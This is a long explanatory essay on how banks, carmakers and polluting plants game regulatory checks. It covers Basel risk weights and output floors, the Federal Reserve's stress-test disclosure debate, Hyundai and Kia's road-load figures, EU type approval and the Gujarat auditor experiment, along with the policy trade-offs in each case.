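The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets and similar exposures, without risk weights. In the opening example it is 80 / 1,200, or 6.7%, whatever the bank says about its borrowers. It would stay at 6.7% even if the bank sold its government bonds and lent the money to struggling companies. Because the leverage ratio alone encourages riskier lending, GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* recommends using it as a check alongside the risk-weighted ratio. *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, a 2012 paper on bank failures in the financial crisis, found that among banks under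 the second Basel agreement, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio predicted it better when that risk was high.

Limits on inputs stop banks from reporting the most extreme values. The EU's minimum for the estimated probability of default is easy to enforce, but it would have made little difference to the German loans, because the average estimate for the quarter of loans that looked safest was 0.06%, already above the minimum. A minimum high enough to correct those estimates would treat all safe companies as equally risky, when the models were supposed to distinguish between them. Requiring banks to use standard values for losses after default limits their discretion more, but also prevents them from using what they know about their collateral.

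With benchmarking, supervisors ask banks to assess the same borrowers and investigate the outliers. Banks can still use their private knowledge, but benchmarking may push a bank with a correct but unusual view towards the average. It also can't detect an error that all the banks share. Comparing estimates with actual defaults can detect such errors, but slowly. If a bank estimates that each of its 200 borrowers has a 0.06% chance of defaulting in a year, and the true chance is 0.53%, it will still see no defaults in about one year out of three. Inspections help to fill this gap. In *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025), the European Central Bank said it plans to gradually increase the number of model investigations it starts on its own initiative. The US also relies on supervisors' stress tests.

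The output floor limits the total benefit a bank can get from modelling. *Basel IV Requires Serious US Review* (Banking Perspectives, 2018) explains that, under the 2017 Basel agreement, a bank's models can't bring its requirement below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. In the example, the standard weights give €1,000 million of risk-weighted assets, so the floor is €725 million. If a bank reported €650 million when the honest figure was €760 million, the floor would cancel about two-thirds of the €110 million reduction. At the EU's 2026 level of 55%, the floor would be €550 million and the bank would keep the full reduction.

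The floor raises capital requirements even for banks whose loans really are safe. If an accurate model gave €500 million in risk-weighted assets, the full floor would raise the requirement from €40 million to €58 million. Once the floor applies, the bank can also replace some of its safest borrowers with riskier ones that have the same standard weight without needing more capital. This was the original complaint about the 1988 rules.

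An EU concession weakens the floor further. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may count a loan to a company without a credit rating at 65% instead of 100% if it estimates the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5%. If the companies in the example have no ratings, an estimate of 0.54% leaves the full floor at €725 million, while an estimate of 0.38% lowers it to about €471 million. The concession therefore makes the floor depend on the model it is supposed to limit, and creates a notch at 0.5% that the main formula does not have.

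The US has had a stricter floor for years. *Reining in capital models is bad for risk management* notes that the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't let the most sophisticated banks hold less capital than the rules for smaller ones would require. A lower estimate therefore often doesn't reduce a large US bank's requirement, though the bank still pays to run the models. In 2023 US regulators proposed ending the use of internal models for loans, but began rewriting the plan after banks objected.

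*Model based capital regulation*, a 2025 review by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, favours simpler rules such as leverage ratios, combined with high capital requirements. It also notes that national regulators weigh stability against their own banks' competitiveness. If a regulator tightens its rules alone, its banks may lose business to foreign banks with more generous models, so it has a reason to phase in a floor slowly or leave gaps in it.

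## Whether bank stress tests should be known in advance

The Federal Reserve estimates a bank's losses in its annual stress test, so the bank can't understate them as it can with its own models. The bank can still choose what to hold on its balance sheet, and if it knows how the Federal Reserve will calculate losses, it can choose holdings that lower the estimate. The Federal Reserve long kept the details of its models secret for this reason. In December 2024, facing a likely lawsuit from banks, it announced that it would disclose them and invite public comment.

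The 2026 test puts 32 banks through a hypothetical recession in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property loses 39% of its value (Federal Reserve, 2026). Each bank supplies detailed data on its loans and securities, and the Federal Reserve's models project its losses, revenue and capital over two years. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden shock to markets.

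Regulators first ran such a test in 2009, when investors had stopped believing what banks said about their mortgage losses. Michael Barr, then at the Treasury and now a Federal Reserve governor, recounts in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that 10 of the 19 banks had to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine of them found private investors within six months.

### From a pass mark to a buffer

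Until 2020, to pass the Federal Reserve's stress test, a bank had to keep its common equity, the part of its capital that absorbs losses first, above 4.5% of risk-weighted assets throughout a hypothetical recession, even after its planned dividends and share buybacks. If it didn't, the Fed could block those payouts. The Fed could also object if it thought the bank planned its capital badly.

The 2020 reform replaced the pass mark with a stress capital buffer, which each bank must hold on top of the 4.5%. Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the calculation:

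buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

The buffer has a minimum of 2.5%, which was previously the fixed buffer for every bank. The table applies both rules to an invented bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a starting capital ratio of 10%. The bank plans payouts worth 2 percentage points, including 0.5 points of dividends. The last column leaves out the surcharges that apply to the biggest banks.

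| Fall in the ratio during the test | Ratio after payouts | Old result | New buffer | Capital needed ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 6.5% | Pass | 2.5% (the minimum) | 35.0 |
| 2.5 points | 5.5% | Pass | 3.0% | 37.5 |
| 3.4 points | 4.6% | Pass | 3.9% | 42.0 |
| 3.6 points | 4.4% | Fail | 4.1% | 43.0 |

The last two rows differ by 0.2 points, which used to be the difference between passing and publicly failing. Now it means the bank must hold $1 billion more capital, because the reform replaced the pass/fail threshold with a requirement that changes gradually with the result.

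The old notch was less steep than it looks, because a bank that saw it was about to fail could submit a smaller payout plan. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all did this in 2015 and passed.

The slope also gives more banks a reason to game the test. Suppose capital costs the bank in the table 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, and a financial hedge costing $40 million a year would reduce its fall by 0.3 points. The hedge would reduce the capital it needs by $1.5 billion, saving $75 million a year. Under the old rule, only a bank that might otherwise fail the test or have to cut its payouts had reason to buy the hedge. Under the new rule, a bank gains from buying it whether its fall is 3 points or 6, unless it is already at the 2.5% minimum.

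Little is known about the reform's effects in practice. The Federal Reserve adopted it in March 2020, as the pandemic began, and within months restricted payouts at all the large banks, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of those effects. Barr thinks in retrospect that the reform may have made the test less valuable, because it narrowed the circumstances that the Board could consider when judging a particular bank. The reform also made each bank's capital requirement change directly with every swing in its test results. After the 2025 test, Goldman Sachs's buffer fell from more than 6% to 3.4%.

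### The argument for secrecy

Barr has made the fullest recent case against publishing the models, in that speech and in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). It rests on roughly these premises:

1. Every model underrates some risks.
2. A bank that knows the model can compare it with its own estimates and find those risks.
3. Capital is expensive, so the bank will move towards the assets that the model underrates. Its requirement falls while its risk stays the same or grows.
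4. Every large bank faces the same model, so many will move in the same direction, and a single error will then affect the whole system.
5. Banks will complain about errors that raise their requirements and keep quiet about those that lower them, so public comment will correct the model in only one direction.

Suppose the published model projects severe-recession losses of 4% on one type of loan and 6% on another, while a bank's own staff expect 8% and 5%. If the bank moves $10 billion from the second type to the first, its projected loss in the test falls by $200 million, but the loss its staff expect in a severe recession rises by $300 million.

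The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third fits the evidence that thinly capitalised banks skew their own models in their favour. The fourth is more speculative. Banks' different customers and skills should limit how far they converge. But Barr also expects banks to invest less in their own risk management if they can manage risk to suit the official model, a result he calls a "model monoculture".

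Before the financial crisis, a federal regulator stress tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the US mortgage market, using a published model that went badly wrong. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), whose study Barr cites, found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates while the rule was in force, even as mortgages became riskier, and that it assumed too mild a fall in house prices. This supports Barr's worry that a model will become outdated if changing it requires a long public process. It is weaker evidence about gaming, since a secret model that nobody updated would have missed the same losses.

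### What banks did around the tests

Barr's best example of gaming comes from the late 2010s, when the models were still secret. Some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But banks would have had to keep renewing them, and the price would have become prohibitive as a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice. The banks hadn't needed the models' equations, because the Federal Reserve's published approach already called for unemployment of at least 10% in the severe scenario.

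Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020), in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, compared tested banks with untested ones. The tested banks raised their capital ratios more in the quarter when the test began, then reversed the increase. This resembles the year-end dips in repo borrowing, and the reversal is hard to explain as a lasting improvement in safety. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the tested banks are the largest in the country and differ from the comparison group in many other ways, and because the pattern doesn't show how much a bank gained from the temporary increase.

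Other studies found changes that the regulators may have wanted. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) concluded that tested banks lent less, particularly to riskier borrowers, and Cortés and colleagues (2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests moved their small-business lending away from riskier markets. A bank that makes fewer risky loans really is safer, but it may also have turned away sound businesses because it feared how the model would rate their loans.

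Banks in Europe have more opportunity to influence their results because they run the official scenarios through their own models. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) found in *Modeling Your Stress Away* that the banks whose projected losses would have risen most between the 2014 and 2016 tests without changes to their models were also the banks whose model changes reduced those losses most.

The macro hedges and the quarter-end increases show that banks respond to a test they only partly understand, but not how much more they would respond if its equations were fully published.

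### The case for publishing

The legal argument became much stronger in 2020, when the test began to set a binding requirement for each bank. The models then worked much like a regulation, and US agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and consider comments on it. Guynn had already argued in 2019, in *Dynamism and transparency in stress testing*, that the Federal Reserve should disclose everything unless secrecy was needed to prevent a specific and serious harm, such as a panic. Michelle Bowman, who now leads the Fed's bank supervision, complained of "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (American Banker, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). Banks could ask for reconsideration, but it was difficult to contest a calculation they couldn't see. Goldman Sachs did get its buffer cut from 6.4% to 6.2% in August 2024, after it supplied more information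 about past expenses.

Predictability is an economic argument for disclosing the tests in advance. A bank deciding whether to expand its credit card business would like to know how much capital the new loans will require. If it can't tell, it may hold a large cushion of capital or not lend at all. The Federal Reserve expects that better planning would let banks supply more credit. Barr regards the cushion as a benefit because it would absorb losses. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar objection in July 2025, according to Banking Dive: "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide."

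Publication would also let outsiders find mistakes. Kupiec points out in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that little is known about how accurate the supervisors' models are, because outsiders cannot check them. He uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that an inaccurate model can push lending towards the wrong places. This is a direct reply to Barr's fifth premise. Banks will report only the errors that hurt them, but academics and former supervisors have no such reason to be selective. It is unclear whether enough of them would work through the documentation every year without pay.

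### When to say what will be tested

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse the choice as a trade-off. If the regulator reveals its model, banks game it. If the regulator keeps the model secret, banks may avoid investments that would benefit society because they fear failing the test.

Suppose a loan would earn a bank $10 million and failing the test would cost it $30 million. If the bank thinks there is a 40% chance that the unseen model will fail it for making the loan, the expected cost is $12 million and it doesn't lend. The regulator could get the bank to lend without revealing the model by making the test easier. If that lowers the chance to 30%, the expected cost falls to $9 million and the bank lends. But an easier test also passes some banks that ought to fail.

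Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can be best, for instance if capital shortfalls do little damage or if banks have a strong appetite for risk, presumably because secrecy restrains such banks less. The best policy is often partial disclosure. A simple version is a cutoff rule, in which the regulator reveals only whether its model falls above or below some line. The Federal Reserve already disclosed some information about its models. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains that the Fed published only a broad description of them until 2018, then added certain equations, key variables and results for hypothetical loan portfolios.

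Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks the question more generally. Imagine 100 miles of road and 10 police patrols that each cover one mile, with a fine of $200 for speeding. If drivers don't know where the patrols are, speeding on any given mile carries an expected fine of

(10 / 100) × $200 = $20

If the police keep their positions secret, a driver who values speeding at $15 a mile obeys the limit everywhere, while one who values it at $25 speeds everywhere. If they announce their positions, both drivers slow down on the 10 patrolled miles and speed on the other 90. Announcing therefore deters the first driver less and the second more. Lazear applies this reasoning to schools. Pupils who learn easily, or for whom the exam matters a lot, will study more of the subject if they don't know the questions. Pupils who find studying very hard may learn something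 only if the teacher tells them what will be on the exam.

A higher capital buffer costs large banks a great deal, which favours keeping the stress test model secret, as it might favour hidden test questions in AI evaluations. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Federal Reserve examines every major portfolio. Banks know what will be tested, but not how much capital the test will require them to hold against each portfolio. Publishing the model would lead them to shift towards assets for which it requires too little.

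Measuring a bank's balance sheet before publishing the test scenarios can provide some of the protection of a random test. The Federal Reserve used to publish its scenarios by mid-February and test the balance sheet from the end of December, so a bank learned the details after the measurement date. It has proposed publishing draft scenarios by October 15 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025) and moving the balance-sheet date to September 30, so banks would still learn the details after that date. This order makes it harder to buy a hedge against a particular recession, but it doesn't stop a bank from choosing loans with the published model in mind.

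### From the lawsuit to the 2026 rules

On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on its stress test models and scenarios. Bank trade associations still sued it the next day. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it published the models.

Barr had suggested an alternative that September. The Board could stop using the test to set capital, which would remove the legal reason for publishing the models, and raise the ordinary requirements to compensate. Most banks would keep a fixed 2.5% buffer, and those with a lot of trading would need more. Because the result would matter less to banks, they would have less reason to game the test, which is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's work on stakes. But capital would fit each bank's risks less closely, and that close fit was the main attraction of the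 2020 buffer. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that had sued, told Banking Dive that the idea was poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

Barr also objected to changes the Board made to the models as it published them. He calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Board expected a new revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies partly on banks' own estimates of income and expenses, which banks now have a reason to make more optimistic.

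In February 2026 the Board froze the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saying that this was the stagnation he had predicted. Because of the freeze, the June test did not change any bank's capital requirements. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform. Gaming of the new models can't explain this, because the 2026 test generally used the 2025 models (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026).

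The Board adopted the final rules six to one on September 30, with Barr voting against. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian report, describes them as largely the same as the proposals. The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Averaging starts in 2028, once there are two years of results from models that the public has commented on.

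The Board expects the changes to roughly halve the year-to-year swings in requirements, which is about what simple arithmetic suggests. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a bank's results in three successive years, the change in its averaged buffer is

(x₂ + x₃)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

instead of x₃ − x₂. If the results vary independently, the typical change is half as large. Averaging doesn't do much against gaming, though. A bank that trims 0.4 points from one year's result used to save 0.4 points for a year, and will now save 0.2 points for two.

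Another change may do more. Each bank with a large trading operation will face two market shocks, and only the larger loss will count. If the shocks would cost a bank $8 billion and $7 billion, a hedge that cuts the first loss by $3 billion lowers the loss that counts by only $1 billion. To reduce it further, the bank would have to hedge against both shocks, which costs more and leaves it somewhat better protected against actual losses.

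Hill (2026) reports in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* that the trade groups told the federal court in Ohio on December 3 that they were dropping the case. The 2027 test will be the first to use the new models. If Barr is right, loans should then grow fastest where the published loss rates are lowest compared with banks' own estimates, and successive revisions of the models should mostly reduce the projected losses. Supervisors already collect the data needed to check the first prediction, and anyone who reads the annual documentation can check the second. But Barr warned in 2025 that if disclosure proved too harmful, the Board couldn't "un-disclose" the models, at least until it had changed them substantially.

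## Self-certification, government retesting and auditors paid by the firm

The Federal Reserve can stress test every large US bank itself because there are so few of them (32 in the 2026 test). Regulators of cars and factories have far more to check, so they usually let others do most of the testing. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard. Under type approval, a public authority must approve each model before it goes on sale, usually based on tests that the maker runs or pays for. Under third-party auditing, a private auditor inspects a firm and reports to the regulator. Any of these systems can include confirmatory testing, in which a regulator or other independent body repeats the maker's test.

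How easily a firm can get away with a false result depends more on who picks the sample, who tests it, who pays for the test and who can punish the firm than on which system the firm is under.

| Arrangement | Who picks the sample | Who tests | Who pays | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle emissions | Manufacturer; EPA for its own checks | Manufacturer; EPA repeats some tests | Each for its own tests | EPA and the Justice Department |
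| US vehicle safety | Manufacturer; the safety regulator for spot checks | Manufacturer; laboratories working for the regulator | Each for its own tests | The safety regulator |
| EU type approval before September 2020 | Mostly the manufacturer | A testing company, or the manufacturer with the company watching | Manufacturer | The national authority that approved the car |
| EU type approval since then | The same, plus public authorities for cars already on the market | The same, plus public authorities | Manufacturer for approval; public authorities for later checks | National authorities and the European Commission |
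| Pollution audits in Gujarat, old system | Auditor, on a date arranged with the plant | An auditor the plant chooses | Plant | State pollution regulator |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, trial | The same, plus unannounced repeat visits | A randomly assigned auditor; engineering colleges repeat some tests | A central fund | State pollution regulator |

### How often regulators check, and what they can charge

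US emissions rules combine the manufacturer's own tests with government approval. EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) explains that a manufacturer applies for a certificate by showing that representative test cars meet the standards. The certificate covers only cars that match the application in every material respect, so a manufacturer that describes a model wrongly can break the law each time it sells a car of that model. The EPA repeats some of the tests before sale, and manufacturers must also test cars that customers have been driving.

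The US uses self-certification for car safety, so a manufacturer can start selling a car without anyone approving its safety first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars and tests them. If a model fails, the manufacturer has to recall it and fix it for free.

| System | Official checks | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US emissions | EPA repeats roughly 15–20% of fuel-economy results | About $59,000 per vehicle (2025) |
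| US safety | No fixed rate | About $28,000 per violation, up to about $139 million for a related series (2025) |
| EU before September 2020 | No EU-wide minimum | Set by each country |
| EU since then | One test for every 40,000 new vehicles, and at least five per country | €30,000 per vehicle from the Commission, besides national penalties |

The European rate is low, but one test can reveal a fault in every car of the same type. Suppose a country registers 2.8 million new vehicles a year, of 350 types. It has to run 70 tests, which could cover a fifth of the types. Only a fifth of those tests have to concern emissions, so the country could run as few as 14 emissions tests, covering 4% of the types. Other countries' tests of the same models would add to this.

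A penalty for each vehicle grows with the number sold, as the gain from cheating usually does, but US law caps the total penalty for safety violations. For a model that sells a million cars, the $139 million cap is only $139 a car. In 2014 General Motors paid the maximum at the time, $35 million, for reporting a deadly ignition-switch defect too late, or about $13 for each of the roughly 2.6 million cars it had recalled. Congress tripled the cap the following year. A recall probably still deters manufacturers more than the penalty does, because a $500 repair on a million cars costs $500 million.

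### How Hyundai and Kia measured road load

When the EPA tests a car on rollers, the rollers have to resist the wheels as much as driving on a road would. The force that slows a car on a level road, called road load, includes wind resistance and friction in the moving parts. Manufacturers measure it with a coastdown test on an outdoor track. The driver reaches a high speed and shifts into neutral, and instruments record how quickly the car slows.

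If a manufacturer reports too low a road load, the laboratory rollers resist too little and the car burns less fuel in the test than it would on the road. Retesting with the same road-load figure wouldn't expose the error, however many cars were tested, because each test would use the same wrong setting.

In 2012 the EPA ran its own coastdown tests on production cars from many manufacturers. Several Hyundai and Kia models had higher road loads than the companies had reported, in some cases substantially higher. The EPA then investigated how the two companies, which shared an emissions testing group, had arrived at their figures. The companies had tested only at temperatures at which their cars coasted farther, and had prepared the tyres to get the best results. They had chosen favourable results from a large number of runs instead of averaging them all. In some cases they had relied mainly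 on runs with a tailwind.

Choosing the favourable runs has the same effect as counting only the lowest of five scores on a hazard test. The other choices also lowered the result, and the EPA concluded that together they had made the figures too low.

In November 2012 the companies lowered the fuel-economy ratings of many of their cars from the 2011 to 2013 model years and offered to compensate owners for the extra fuel. Two years later they settled with the US government and California over about 1.18 million cars. They agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty, then the largest under the Clean Air Act, and to spend about $50 million on better procedures and audits. They also gave up 4.75 million emission credits, which manufacturers can trade or use to meet their targets. The EPA estimated the credits' value at more than $200 million. The companies denied the violations in the consent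 decree (EPA, 2014), so the settlement didn't establish whether they had meant to mislead anyone.

Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, said the penalty would show that "cheating is not profitable". The cost model gives a way to check this. If C is the $200 million in credits that the companies would have had to do without, and shading cost them nothing, then shading paid if

200 > q × (200 + 100 + 50)

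The right side includes 200 because a company that is caught has to give the credits back. Shading was therefore profitable if the chance of detection, q, was below 57%. This break-even point is a rough estimate, since compensation for owners and damage to the companies' reputation would lower it, while extra sales from better fuel-economy labels would raise it. Still, before 2012 a manufacturer could reasonably have put the chance that the EPA would check its road-load figures well below 57%.

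The law allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 a car, which could have totaled about $44 billion. At that level, a detection chance of half a percent would have been enough to make shading unprofitable. The companies paid a penalty of about $85 a car. A manufacturer deciding whether to cheat is more likely to look at past settlements than at the legal maximum.

The settlement also required audits of cars sold to the public until the companies had improved their procedures. The audit team had to be independent of the original testers and couldn't see their data. This helps even if everyone is honest, because testers who don't know the earlier result can't be tempted to keep adjusting until they match it.

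### Europe's attempt to make approval more independent

Before the EU changed its rules, a manufacturer could choose which country's authority to apply to, and approval from one country was valid in all the others. The manufacturer paid a testing company, called a technical service, to run or watch the tests. This gave technical services a reason to be easy to work with, and national authorities that wanted the business may have felt some of the same pressure.

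According to Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect*, only the authority that had approved a car could order recalls or impose sanctions. Officials in another country who suspected a defeat device had to ask that authority to act. It would then have had to admit that it should have rejected the car, possibly one made by an important local employer.

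The Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* gives two reasons for the reform in Regulation 2018/858. A 2013 Commission review had called for more checks on cars in use and clearer rules on recalls, and the emissions scandal followed in 2015. The Council adopted the regulation in May 2018, and it has applied since September 2020.

The regulation (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) leaves the original approval mostly unchanged and adds checks afterwards. Each country has to keep the officials who approve cars separate from those who check them on the market, although both can work in the same organisation. The officials who do the checks can enter a company's premises, take vehicles and demand access to software and algorithms. The Commission also runs tests at its own expense. If it hires a technical service, it can't use the one that ran the original approval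 test.

The Commission can borrow registered cars from their owners, or choose production cars that the manufacturer must supply for fair compensation. Borrowed cars are probably the safer choice, because the manufacturer has less opportunity to prepare them. The Commission has to publish its findings and name the manufacturer, so a failed test can damage a company's reputation even without a fine.

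Manufacturers must also give the Commission the settings it needs to reproduce the original test. Repeating that test wouldn't expose a defeat device like Volkswagen's, and it would expose a false road-load figure only if the Commission measured the road load again. But the regulation also lets the authorities test cars on the road and take remote measurements of passing cars.

Only tests by or for public authorities count in deciding whether a car breaks the rules. But the authorities have to take account of results from recognised third parties when they plan their checks, so outside researchers like the West Virginia team can give officials a reason to test a car.

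The Commission also reviews the national authorities, partly by checking a random sample of the approvals they have granted. This makes it riskier for an authority to attract manufacturers by being lenient. The reform's effect on pollution is hard to separate from that of the EU's road test for NOx, introduced three years earlier.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, set up an audit system for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But a plant could still choose an auditor with a reputation for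 leniency.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

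Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings without warning. Half of these back-checks took place within 10 days of the auditor's visit.
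- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated tests at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance, which let the researchers compare the two systems. The table shows the results for particles from boiler chimneys, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. A reading from 75% to 100% of the limit counts as just below it.

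| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but 59% of back-check readings exceeded it. Most of the bunching therefore came from false reports, not from plants reducing their pollution just enough to comply. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring.

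Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining pile-up of particle readings shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the new system. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so better auditors joining the trial can't fully explain the improvement.

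### Cleaner plants, but mostly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution fell slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports an overall reduction of 28%.

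The share of readings within the limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Most of the reduction came from plants far above the limits, and this fits how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power or water less than 10% of the time, so a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. For readings more than 10 times the limit, it made these threats more than 70% of the time.

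The average reduction in pollution also depends heavily on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think these readings were genuine, because the same plants had done badly before and on other pollutants. Either way, the evidence that the new system made reporting more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much it reduced pollution.

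The experiment tested the four changes as a package, and its sample was too small to test them separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some weaker evidence suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no such jump at the other plants. Something else could have changed at the same time, but accuracy pay is the most obvious explanation.

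Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to work poorly alone. If the regulator only raised auditors' fees, auditors could keep the money and go on inventing results. If it only added back-checks, auditors would still win business by being known as lenient. If it only assigned auditors at random, their fees could be too low to pay for proper measurements.

The cost model also applies to the auditors. Under the old system, an auditor who reported honestly could lose a client and perhaps deter others. Random assignment and central payment removed most of that risk, so even a small penalty could make honesty worthwhile. Under accuracy pay, the highest and lowest rates differed by 17,500 rupees, or about $350 an audit, which probably wouldn't have been enough if auditors could still lose several clients by reporting honestly.

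### What India did with the results

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now matches auditors with plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose the pairings. Plants are paying for the audits again, at a fixed fee, but they have much less influence than before as long as they can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes the study's influence partly to its clear recommendations and the researchers' continued work with government agencies. 3ie helped fund the study, so it had an interest in showing that the study was useful.

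In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits, which also require random assignment. The rules bar auditors from inspecting firms in which they have a financial interest, but leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines. Those guidelines will matter a great deal, because an auditor who is paid too little has a reason to inspect less carefully, no matter who assigned the work.

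If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. This could work like a back-check, but a firm might also escape an honest audit by influencing an official. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students published by Law and Other Things, objects that the override makes the audits merely advisory. The students also criticise the rules for not requiring the reports to be published, and suggest that regulators could instead review a random sample of audits. Random reviews would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

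The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken if, for example, the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

### When self-certification works

One argument for self-certification is speed. Suppose manufacturers launch 300 models a year and the regulator's laboratory can test 200. If every model needs a government test before it goes on sale, 100 will be waiting after one year and 200 after two. Under self-certification, all 300 can go on sale each year, and the regulator can use its 200 tests on the models that worry it most.

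Manufacturers also have the laboratories, the engineers and the best knowledge of where their products are likely to fail. A regulator would have to spend public money to duplicate them and would probably still know less. Self-certification leaves responsibility clearly with the manufacturer. A regulator that has approved a product may be reluctant to find fault with it later, as the old European system showed.

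Outside audits aren't always better than self-certification. Under Gujarat's old system, plants paid for audits that the regulator didn't trust and so largely ignored. The regulator might have learned as much from the plants' own declarations, at less cost.

But self-certification works only if cheating is a bad bet. In the cost model, that depends on the chance of detection, q, and the penalty, F. It helps to divide q into two parts:

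q = p × s

Here p is the chance that the regulator checks a model, and s is the chance that the check exposes the shading. If shading itself costs nothing and has no commercial downside, it doesn't pay when

F > C / (p × s)

The table uses the earlier invented obligation of $40 million. The values of p and s are also invented.

| What the regulator does | p | s | Penalty needed ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
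| Repeats the maker's test on the maker's sample | 0.2 | 0.05 | More than 4,000 |
| Repeats the test on a product bought from a shop | 0.2 | 0.5 | More than 400 |
| Runs a different test on a product bought from a shop | 0.2 | 0.9 | More than about 222 |
| Does the same for half of all models | 0.5 | 0.9 | More than about 89 |

The regulator checks the same share of models in the first three rows, but the penalty it needs falls from over $4 billion to about $222 million. Buying the sample independently would have exposed the notches that Daihatsu cut in its test cars' doors, and a different test exposed Hyundai's and Kia's road-load figures. Testing more models helps too, but only if the test can detect the problem.

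As with Hyundai and Kia, a company's incentive to shade its results depends on the penalty it expects to pay if caught, rather than the legal maximum. A regulator can make up for small penalties by checking more often, but only up to a point. If the expected penalty is smaller than the gain, the company profits from shading its results even when it is certain to be caught.

Self-certification also depends on society being able to tolerate the harm that occurs before the regulator finds a false result. A recall can replace faulty airbags before most of them are needed, but it can't remove pollution that people have already breathed. Volkswagen sold its diesels in the US for more than six years before admitting that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. The case for an independent test before release is much stronger where the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, even if the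 test causes delay.

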